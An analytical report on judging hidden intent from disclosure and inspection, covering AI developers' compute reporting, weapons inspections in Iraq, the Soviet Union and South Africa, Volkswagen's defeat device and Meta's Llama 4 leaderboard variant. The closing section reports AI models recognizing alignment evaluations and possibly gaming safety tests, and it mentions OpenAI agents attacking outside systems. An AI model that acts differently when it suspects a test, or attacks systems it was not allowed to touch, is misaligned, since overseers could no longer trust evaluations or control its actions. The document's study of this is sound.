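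Outsiders don't agree on which chips trained V4. Tom's Hardware described the model as trained on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, entirely outside Nvidia's supply chain. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei's processors were used but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown. The origin of the pre-training data is even less clear, since DeepSeek describes it only as public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties.

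A company can have several innocent reasons to publish less. If it is under investigation over its chips, its lawyers will advise against listing them, and a mixed cluster is harder to summarize in a table. The cost may also have been less impressive this time. DeepSeek clearly considers some of this information valuable. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a leaked transcript covered the company's computing infrastructure in detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek then paused its next round of fundraising, with Liang reportedly frustrated by the leak. His private remarks may be franker than a technical report, though he was trying to raise money from the people he was speaking to.

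### American developers publish less about training

OpenAI stopped publishing the training compute of its leading models well before DeepSeek became famous for publishing its own. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

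A developer can have two coherent reasons for withholding a compute figure. Competitors can learn from it, and a figure that shows how cheaply someone can build a powerful model may encourage people who shouldn't have one. A developer with hidden aims could give the same reasons.

Silence is now normal among the largest developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, nine of these concern computing, including the amount used in the final run, the amount used with experiments included, and the energy and water consumed. Wan and colleagues gave these scores:

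| Company | Share of the nine compute items disclosed |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek (for R1) | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Midjourney, Mistral | 0% |

The average was 26%. Some companies have become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations) but not in 2025. The researchers also found that the makers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

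The table's scores fit Ding's model of safety warnings, in which the laboratory with the most valuable lead withholds the most. They are therefore a poor ranking of good intentions. IBM's final run cost $2 million, so its rivals would learn little of value from the details. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero, but they were the first two companies to sign testing agreements with the US government and have since brought in outside evaluators.

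### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing a different kind of figure, on how much its staff use AI to do research. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organization, AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one a person worked. Fortune (2026) called the September account "unusually granular."

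OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 18, 2026) put the median at $2,400 a day. Agents were completing 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

None of this is training compute. List prices include a profit margin that OpenAI doesn't charge itself, so the dollar amounts can't be turned into operations. The September post comes closer where it describes the safety restrictions OpenAI imposed on Astra on August 7. In the following week, the use of chips for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models, which made up about 85% of the loss. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, but the percentages reveal more than they seem to. If *A* is the earlier amount for Astra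 and *B* the amount for everything else, then

0.172 *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 *A*,

so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in this category, and the total fell by only about 2%. A rival can do this sum as easily as a regulator.

OpenAI said it hoped to encourage "a norm of public disclosure" and wanted the law to require such tracking from every developer, while protecting proprietary information. It published the September post after its agents had attacked outside systems, when it had good reason to want to look responsible. But the August figures aren't wholly flattering, because they show that restrictions on one model mostly moved the work to others, which a critic of voluntary safety measures could quote against the company.

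### Intent, efficiency or strength

DeepSeek's disclosure is good evidence of efficiency. A wasteful developer would have found it hard to publish the same numbers alongside a model that anyone could download and test. OpenAI's usage figures are better evidence of strength, because they indicate to customers, investors and rivals that its AI already does a large part of its research. Both companies had commercial reasons to publish, regardless of what they meant to do with their technology.

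Neither disclosure shows much about intent. In the worked example, a developer with hidden aims accepts scrutiny when the probability of detection is low. Here that probability is close to zero, because the developer chooses which model to report on and the figures cover only that model. A company with a secret military project could have published V3's table, and every figure in it could have been true.

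A developer's silence about compute is also hard to interpret. Grossman's buyers assume the worst when a label doesn't give the number of apples, because they all agree that more apples are better, but readers of a compute figure disagree about what would be bad news. A small number may disappoint an investor and a large one may alarm a worried neighbor, so a silent developer could be hiding either.

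Published computing figures would be better evidence of intent if they covered all of a developer's chips and someone independent checked the total, as proposals for states to monitor each other's data centers would require. A hidden training run the size of V3's would use about 15% of a year's capacity on a cluster like DeepSeek's. An auditor would notice that much missing if they could account for the cluster's use to within 5%, but not if they could only do so to within 20%.

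## Weapons inspections in Iraq, the Soviet Union and South Africa

Inspectors can account for everything a country declares and still miss what it leaves out. On November 27, 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, announced that its inspectors had visited Iraq and could account for all the material under their supervision. A British minister repeated this to Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The finding may well have been accurate, but it covered only material that Iraq had declared. Iraq was also running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at Tuwaitha, the research center that inspectors regularly visited.

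### What inspectors could see at Tuwaitha

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare all its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors came regularly to check that the declared material was still there. They didn't normally look for undeclared material, according to Robert Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected sites in both Iraq and South Africa, adds that the agency could demand a special inspection of a suspicious place but almost never did, because confronting a government could set off a crisis.

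At Tuwaitha, Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three buildings. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high surrounded the site to protect it from air attack, and inspectors didn't know what lay behind them. Dimitri Perricos, a Greek inspector who went there just after the 1991 Gulf War, describes this in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Before he left, he got permission to show his team one aerial photograph. It revealed a large development area that no inspector had ever entered.

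Some governments knew more than the inspectors. American intelligence had identified a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim as a secret source of refined uranium ore, but the IAEA had not. In March 1992 the IAEA acknowledged in its bulletin that before the war it had seen press speculation about secret work in Iraq but no hard information. Inspectors at Tuwaitha therefore had a good chance of noticing if declared fuel went missing but almost no chance of finding the weapons program.

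After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a UN Security Council resolution required it to accept inspections anywhere. Its first declaration, on April 27, listed only the material the IAEA already knew about, according to the FAS guide to Iraq's nuclear program. The first inspectors went to Tuwaitha and to Tarmiya, which the Iraqis called a chemical plant. In Vienna, a veteran of the wartime American bomb project studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, which showed two halls. He said Iraq meant to enrich uranium to 5% in the larger hall and to higher levels in the smaller one.

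*Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90% for most weapons. Iraq was trying to do this with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. The second inspection team tracked the equipment to military camps, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. While some waited at the front gate, others photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

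### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to what it had missed by writing the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional supplement to a country's inspection agreement. A country that signs it must give a much fuller account of its nuclear activities and keep it up to date. Inspectors gain greater powers to ask questions and enter suspicious places. They can also compare the country's account with open sources and information from other governments.

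The IAEA later argued that if inspectors had had such authority in 1991, they would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because inspectors were already on the site and only needed permission to see more of it. The argument is less convincing for Al Qaim and Tarmiya, because someone would first have had to suspect those sites. Iraq could also have declined to sign an agreement granting such authority.

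Because the protocol is optional, a country that signs it is choosing to make any violation easier to detect. This makes signing more informative than admitting inspectors under the old rules. Inspectors may still miss something, however. Kelley reports that some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul in 2014, two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material.

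### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors with little left to hide

The Security Council assigned nuclear inspections to the IAEA and inspections of chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq resisted both for about four years. Photographs in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* show that technicians melted equipment into steel ingots to disguise it. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings and seized thousands of pages of documents, including two progress reports on the nuclear weapons program. Iraq let them leave with the documents after a standoff of several days in a parking lot.

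By the end of 1992, inspectors had destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear facilities and had accounted for, destroyed or removed its highly enriched uranium. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the former weapons program, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the earlier obstruction and handed over many documents it had withheld. The IAEA's chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, later said in Dawn that by December 1998 inspectors saw no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to make useful amounts of weapons material.

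The UN inspectors withdrew that month, shortly before American bombing began, and Iraq then refused to let them back. It still let the IAEA count sealed uranium at Tuwaitha once a year, the same narrow kind of inspection it had accepted in the 1980s, and IAEA (2002) reported that Iraq cooperated with the January 2002 visit. Iraq did not let inspectors return with wide powers until late 2002, when an invasion looked likely. Kelley describes its cooperation then as extensive. The inspectors found no revived nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

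After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of American and other experts, could go anywhere in the country. According to the Acronym Institute, the group's first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of programs, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons. Its second head, Charles Duelfer, could also draw on interviews with Saddam. In the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Duelfer concluded that Saddam too often chose confrontation over cooperation.

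Duelfer's main explanation was that Saddam had two aims that were hard to reconcile. According to the report, as quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, he wanted to end the UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. Convincing inspectors that the weapons were gone would help end the sanctions, but it would also mean giving them the documents, equipment and names of experts that he would need to start again. Saddam also wanted to limit foreign intrusion and avoid losing face. Duelfer also stressed that Saddam valued such weapons above all as protection against Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. Saddam therefore had a reason not to reveal that they were gone.

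Kelley's account suggests some less calculated reasons. Inspectors had destroyed many items before examining them properly, because they feared that the inspections might end early. Iraqi officials later refused to answer questions about these items, saying the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed. Espionage was also a real danger. Nearly all the American nuclear inspectors belonged to the intelligence branch of the US Department of Energy, and intelligence officers from several countries briefed and debriefed inspectors in Bahrain. Even a government with no banned weapons would have hated letting its enemies see its military sites, so the common cost, in the terms of the worked example, was very high.

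This makes obstruction weak evidence that a state possesses weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance of possession at 0.7 and expects 95% of states with weapons to obstruct inspections. If only 5% of states without weapons would also obstruct, obstruction raises the estimate to 0.98. If 60% of them would, it raises the estimate only to 0.79. In that second case, a search with an 80% chance of finding any weapons lowers the estimate to 0.42 if it finds nothing. This example illustrates why the empty searches of 2002 and 2003 should have counted for more than Iraq's earlier obstruction.

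Saddam's obstruction was better evidence of his intentions than of his weapons. If Duelfer was right, Saddam had hidden aims, because he meant to keep a capability that he would have lost by revealing it. In that case, the Western governments that distrusted him were right to do so, but it didn't follow that he had the weapons.

### The Soviet institutes

The Soviet Union was one of three governments with special responsibilities under the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors. In 1973, two years before the treaty came into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization whose institutes did research, development and production for a weapons program. By joining the treaty, the Soviet Union risked some embarrassment if anyone discovered the program, but nothing in the treaty would help anyone discover it.

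In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The most detailed account of what followed is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist and government adviser who went on the visits to Soviet sites. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then negotiated which sites the experts would see, how long they would stay and what they could record. These talks took long enough for the institutes to clean up and prepare cover stories.

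The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Soviet officials showed them a good deal, but disguised or closed off the most revealing parts:

- At Obolensk, they kept visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs, citing quarantine rules.
- At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox. Senior officials contradicted them, but couldn't explain why the virus was there.
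- In Leningrad, they said that the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

Kelly mentions no incident at a fourth site, Chekhov. The visitors had no chance to examine documents, argued with their hosts over taking samples, and found no conclusive proof of a weapons program. But because Pasechnik had told them what to expect, they learned from the evasions. A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, later confirmed the deception. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had accompanied the visits on the Soviet side.

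The Soviet government demanded visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites and saw derelict equipment from the weapons program the United States had ended in 1969. The team claimed the Americans were keeping this equipment in reserve. Kelly regards the Soviet demand as a way to draw attention away from Soviet conduct, though he concedes it kept the visits going. The demand may also have helped persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners.

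### How the trilateral process lapsed

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had violated the treaty. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for commercial secrets. They were to negotiate access to military sites separately.

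American and British experts visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They saw large production facilities built to withstand attack, test chambers for airborne germs, and space for equipment to fill weapons. But they were allowed only four sites, and the Russians defined a site by legal ownership. If a suspicious building next door belonged to another organization, the visitors would have had to give up another site to see it. Kelly reports that this problem arose at three of the four sites.

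Return visits showed that openness can burden honest parties too. Russian experts visited two Pfizer pharmaceutical plants in the United States in February 1994, but Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have compromised Pfizer's commercial interests, but the industry's angry reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a proposed inspection system for the biological weapons treaty.

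Meanwhile the talks made little progress. Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their own former weapons programs in April 1994, and the account Russia gave in October fell well short of what they expected. A proposed set of rules would have limited visits to two days. Britain and the United States never got into the Russian military sites, where Kelly believed the core of the program lay. The three governments also had other business with one another that seemed more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply, and the process ended.

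Russia's secrecy was the main problem, but that unanswered letter suggests its partners had lost interest too. An observer who knew only that the visits had stopped could not have told whether Russia had ended them to hide something.

In 2002, Kelly compared Russia with Iraq, where he had also led inspections. He thought it only "remotely possible" that both countries had ended their programs, since neither had fully accounted for them. Within two years, the Iraq Survey Group had found no stockpiles in Iraq. Even an inspector with his experience found it hard to tell a concealed program from one that a government had abandoned but would not explain.

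### South Africa before and after the announcement

South Africa built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1989, when it was not a member of the NPT. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program and in February 1990 ordered officials to dismantle the six bombs and an unfinished seventh. By September 6, 1991, they had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

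The NPT didn't require South Africa to reveal what it had done before joining, and at first it declared its uranium but not its bombs. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors asked to visit two suspicious sites and got access. At Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, their hosts said a metal building was an air force store and workshop. The inspectors found no evidence of nuclear testing there. At the Pelindaba research center, their hosts described Building 5000 as an abandoned facility for general reactor research.

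Both descriptions left out the most important facts. Vastrap had two deep shafts for nuclear tests, and scientists had used Building 5000 to check that the bomb design would work. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security reported in 1994 that Western intelligence had told the IAEA about Building 5000. Inspectors had also become suspicious because South Africa had declared so much weapon-grade uranium metal. Nevertheless, in September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. That was a fair description of the uranium, but the IAEA had reported a similar finding about Iraq two years earlier, when Iraq had an active weapons program. Outsiders could not have distinguished the two countries using the IAEA's conclusions alone.

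De Klerk announced on March 24, 1993, that the bombs had existed. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, told Albright that the government had waited because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and because of the political conflict at home. The African National Congress, then the main opposition, had also been accusing the government of hiding weapons material, and de Klerk acknowledged these accusations in his speech.

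After the announcement, South Africa invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with the program, and other places on request. The agency's inspectors could already check the country's uranium, but they had no right to investigate the history of the bombs. Kelley found that officials granted every request. South Africa and the agency had agreed in advance that inspectors would not examine the military systems that might have carried the bombs or ask who had supplied the program from abroad, since naming suppliers could lead to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. South Africa separately let American experts destroy much of its missile capability.

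### Checking the uranium

Inspectors needed to know whether South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared. A plant can't create uranium-235, so the amount that enters should match the amount that leaves:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted leftovers.

If South Africa had hidden some of its enriched uranium, the uranium-235 in the declared enriched uranium and the depleted uranium would add up to less than the amount that entered the plant. The first calculations did show a gap, but it had an innocent explanation. The plant had measured its enriched uranium carefully and its depleted uranium less so, because the depleted uranium was worth little. In a hypothetical 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of only 0.05 percentage points in the uranium-235 content would be 50 kilograms, about as much as one bomb contained.

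The inspectors therefore also worked out how much the plant could have produced, using thousands of operating records that covered its shutdowns, technical problems and chemical losses. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work greatly reduced the gap, and that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount. The size of the arsenal also fits Albright's estimate that the plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched enough for South Africa's bombs. The first bomb took about 55 kilograms, so there was enough for about seven.

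Other inspectors examined the weapons program itself. They compared logbooks kept when the bombs were built with handwritten lists made when they were dismantled, and checked the serial numbers on surviving parts against both. They traced the uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the weapons makers and back. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and concrete. Kelley, the only nuclear weapons engineer on the agency's staff, spent about 30 days in the field assessing the weapons. Inspectors in Iraq spent roughly 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. The difference partly reflects the size of the two programs, but cooperation clearly saved inspectors a great deal of time.

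### What South Africa couldn't prove

Some doubts remained because South Africa had destroyed some records and never kept others. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the program's documents on March 17, 1993, and officials finished most of it on March 23, the day before his speech. They had kept no records of dismantling the first bomb, which was built only for demonstration, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments. There was a good reason to destroy designs, since they could help someone else build a bomb, and the inspectors themselves asked for the remaining sensitive drawings and parts to be destroyed. But the destruction also removed some of the evidence that might have shown whether South Africa had hidden an eighth bomb.

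The agency worded its conclusions cautiously. It found "no indication" that any sensitive parts remained in usable form, and considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium figures matched. Hans Blix, its director general at the time, said in the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister* that categorical statements were impossible in this kind of work. The ANC welcomed the disclosure but kept asking questions. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

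South Africa's openness after March 1993 was still much stronger evidence of benign intent than anything Iraq or the Soviet Union had offered. The inspectors could choose what to examine, and to hide a bomb South Africa would have had to get it past largely independent checks of uranium, buildings, parts and people. *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa* later pointed out that access at "any time, any place" went beyond what even the Additional Protocol requires. But South Africa had already destroyed its bombs when it offered this access, so it had much less to lose. Its behavior between 1991 and 1993 is a better guide to how a government acts while it still has a secret.

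### Why a government with hidden aims lets inspectors in

In the worked example, an actor with hidden aims accepts inspection when

benefit of accepting + cost of refusing > common cost + *p* × penalty if caught.

A government's motives for accepting a partial inspection affect different parts of this inequality. Historians can document some motives better than others, because governments rarely record why they let inspectors in.

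The clearest motive for a state hiding a weapons program to accept inspections is a low probability of detection, *p*. Iraq could admit inspectors to Tuwaitha because its escorts decided which buildings the inspectors could enter. The Soviet Union had months to clean up the institutes before the first visit, and Russia later kept its military sites closed. These inspections all carried some risk, as the smallpox admission at Koltsovo showed, but much less than an unrestricted search would have.

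Treaty membership increases the benefit of accepting inspections. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Iraq ran research reactors on highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. If Iraq had left the treaty or barred inspectors, it would have revealed what it was doing. Cooperation can depend closely on the benefit, as it did in Libya. Libya gave up a secret nuclear program in 2003 and handed over bomb drawings that Western intelligence hadn't known it had, but Kelley reports that it quickly stopped cooperating once it had got the sanctions lifted.

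A government also benefits from a clean record it can cite. In 2002 Iraq's statement *Iraq Implements Its Previous Nuclear Programme* cited 560 IAEA inspections by 40 teams and claimed that Iraq had met its obligations. Its nuclear program had ended by then, so the record was partly deserved. In 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute and concluded that nothing improper was going on there. American and British observers, who had asked most of the questions, thought the inquiry superficial.

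Pressure makes refusing inspections more damaging. Gorbachev issued his invitation after Bush and Thatcher challenged him, and Iraq accepted unlimited inspections in 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire. In the worked example, an actor that is certain to be caught loses 14 by accepting, so it still accepts if it would lose more than 14 by refusing. Iraq's cooperation in late 2002, under threat of invasion, therefore showed very little about its intentions, although what the inspectors found was still good evidence about its weapons.

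The host can also benefit from inspections by learning what the inspectors know, which lowers *p* on the next visit. Iraqi officials saw American site maps, started using the building numbers on them, and later refused to explain how these corresponded to their own. Kelley calls this a huge advantage to Iraq. Under the trilateral agreement, visitors had to state their concerns about a site when they gave notice and again when they arrived, so the Russians knew what the visitors would be looking for. Neither case proves that a government admitted inspectors to learn these things, but both governments could have used what they learned.

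Finally, the people who accept an inspection may not be the people with something to hide. The inequality treats a government as a single actor, but a president may gain most of the benefit while the officials who run a secret program would bear most of the penalty. Gorbachev's original invitation had no conditions, and Soviet negotiators later added the demand for return visits. Yeltsin admitted the violations, but Russia's military sites stayed closed. It is unclear how far either president opposed his own officials or went along with them. Even a sincere invitation from a leader shows little about the intentions of the people running the laboratories, and many of Biopreparat's senior directors still had their jobs in 2002.

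## Tests passed with a different version: Volkswagen and Llama 4

A company can mislead a tester without restricting the tester's access if its product behaves differently during the test than it does for customers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this in the United States for about seven years. The tests were compulsory, because a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every vehicle it sells there, as *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), explains. Submitting to the tests therefore showed nothing about Volkswagen's intent, but passing them should have shown that the cars were clean.

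Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected when an emissions test was under way and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, requested the tests that exposed Volkswagen because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It knew that European diesels emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and diesels built for the stricter American limits looked like good examples of low emissions. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved, dates the request to November 2012. A team at West Virginia University tested three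 cars the following spring.

ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team put portable measuring equipment in three cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on set routes in California. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen gave off 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. Both passed in CARB's laboratory. The BMW mostly met the standard even on the road, so the Volkswagen results couldn't be blamed on diesel engines in general.

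Thompson, Carder and colleagues published these results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, but Volkswagen did not confess for another 16 months. It blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but CARB found afterward that road emissions were still too high. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth to CARB on September 3, 2015, when regulators were refusing to certify the next year's diesels without an explanation.

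Volkswagen could hold out because a gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove deceit. ICCT (2014) compiled data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, which emitted on average about seven times Europe's limit for nitrogen oxides. Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can raise emissions above those measured in a gentle laboratory cycle.

### The penalty and the odds

Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that the EPA's first allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Later allegations about larger models brought the total to about 590,000, and Volkswagen said that 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016 the company agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims, mostly by buying back or repairing cars, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.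 By 2020 the scandal had cost it more than €30 billion worldwide.

The two American sums come to about $32,000 per car. Suppose, to invent a figure, that cheating saved $1,000 on each car. With that penalty, it paid only if the detection probability was below

1,000 / 32,000 ≈ 0.03.

But Volkswagen had reason to expect a much smaller penalty. It said in March 2016 that the largest comparable American fine before the scandal had been $100 million for about 1.1 million cars, or roughly $91 each. A company that expected to pay $91 per car would cheat to save $1,000 per car even if it were certain to be caught.

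The detection probability depended almost entirely on the kind of test. In the laboratory it was close to zero, and on the road it was close to 1, since both Volkswagens failed by a wide margin. So the company was really betting that nobody would take its cars out on the road with the right equipment. About six years passed between the first sales and the published study. If one discovery in six years is taken as a yearly chance of one in six, the chance of exposure within *n* years is

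1 − (5/6)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 0.31 after two years and 0.72 after seven. A single case can't establish a rate, and this one is probably too high as a guide to cheating in general, because nobody can count the cheats that were never discovered.

Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that the EPA had written to manufacturers that it was adding tests designed to find such software. An official said the agency would not tell them what the new tests were. From 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

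### Llama 4's place on the leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, run by LMArena, where anyone can send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. An experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation earned the score, not the version that Meta released.

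Meta had disclosed the tuning in small print, and its announcement called the variant an "experimental chat version". After users noticed that the model they could download answered quite differently from the variant, a spokesperson said that Meta experimented with all types of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions.

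LMArena replied that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contested match-ups and said it was changing its rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible. It also added the released version of Maverick, which ranked about 32nd. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

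Meta's case is milder than Volkswagen's because Meta disclosed the substitution in small print, which a company trying to deceive everyone would have left out. But Meta still gained from readers who skipped the small print. People discovered the substitution within days because Meta had let anyone download the released model and compare it with the tested version.

### Twenty-seven private attempts

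Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. The study examined about 2 million match-ups involving 243 models from 42 developers. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested any. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to LMArena about how its model was treated.

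Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if every variant is equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Those scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 equally good entries should land about two standard deviations above their average, so a developer could expect to gain roughly 22 points by luck alone. On the Arena's scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of its matches equal to

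1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

or 53% for a lead of 22. That is a slight edge over an opponent, but worth several places in a crowded ranking. Real variants also differ in quality, which increases the gain. How much it increases is unclear, since the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

A developer that enters more models also gets more of the public's questions to learn from. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer can therefore raise a model's test score without making it much better at the work the test is meant to represent.

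LMArena disputed the paper's accuracy and said that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024. It argued that a company that submits more models than its rivals isn't treating them unfairly. It also rejected the researchers' main demand, that every score be published permanently, saying it makes no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public can't try. It was more receptive to their criticism of how often each model appears in matches, and said it would design a new method.

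The objection about unreleased models is reasonable before a launch but much weaker afterward. Once Llama 4 was out, LMArena could have told readers that Meta had tried 27 variants, and doing so would not have revealed anything Meta still had to keep secret.

### When the model suspects a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized a test, and Meta's staff chose the variant that went to the Arena. An AI model may also recognize a test without anyone intending it to. AISI reported on December 2, 2026 that in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of AISI's findings, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*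 (Chow, 2026) reported that within months, Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models.

Mythos 5.2 was being tested, so its suspicion was correct. The 96% figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or that the model would behave badly if it thought it was unobserved. The figure also comes from one test and doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it were suspicious just as often there, suspicion couldn't explain a difference between tests and real use.

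Anthropic's own audits used a different measure, the share of transcripts in which a model's awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether the change was for better or worse.

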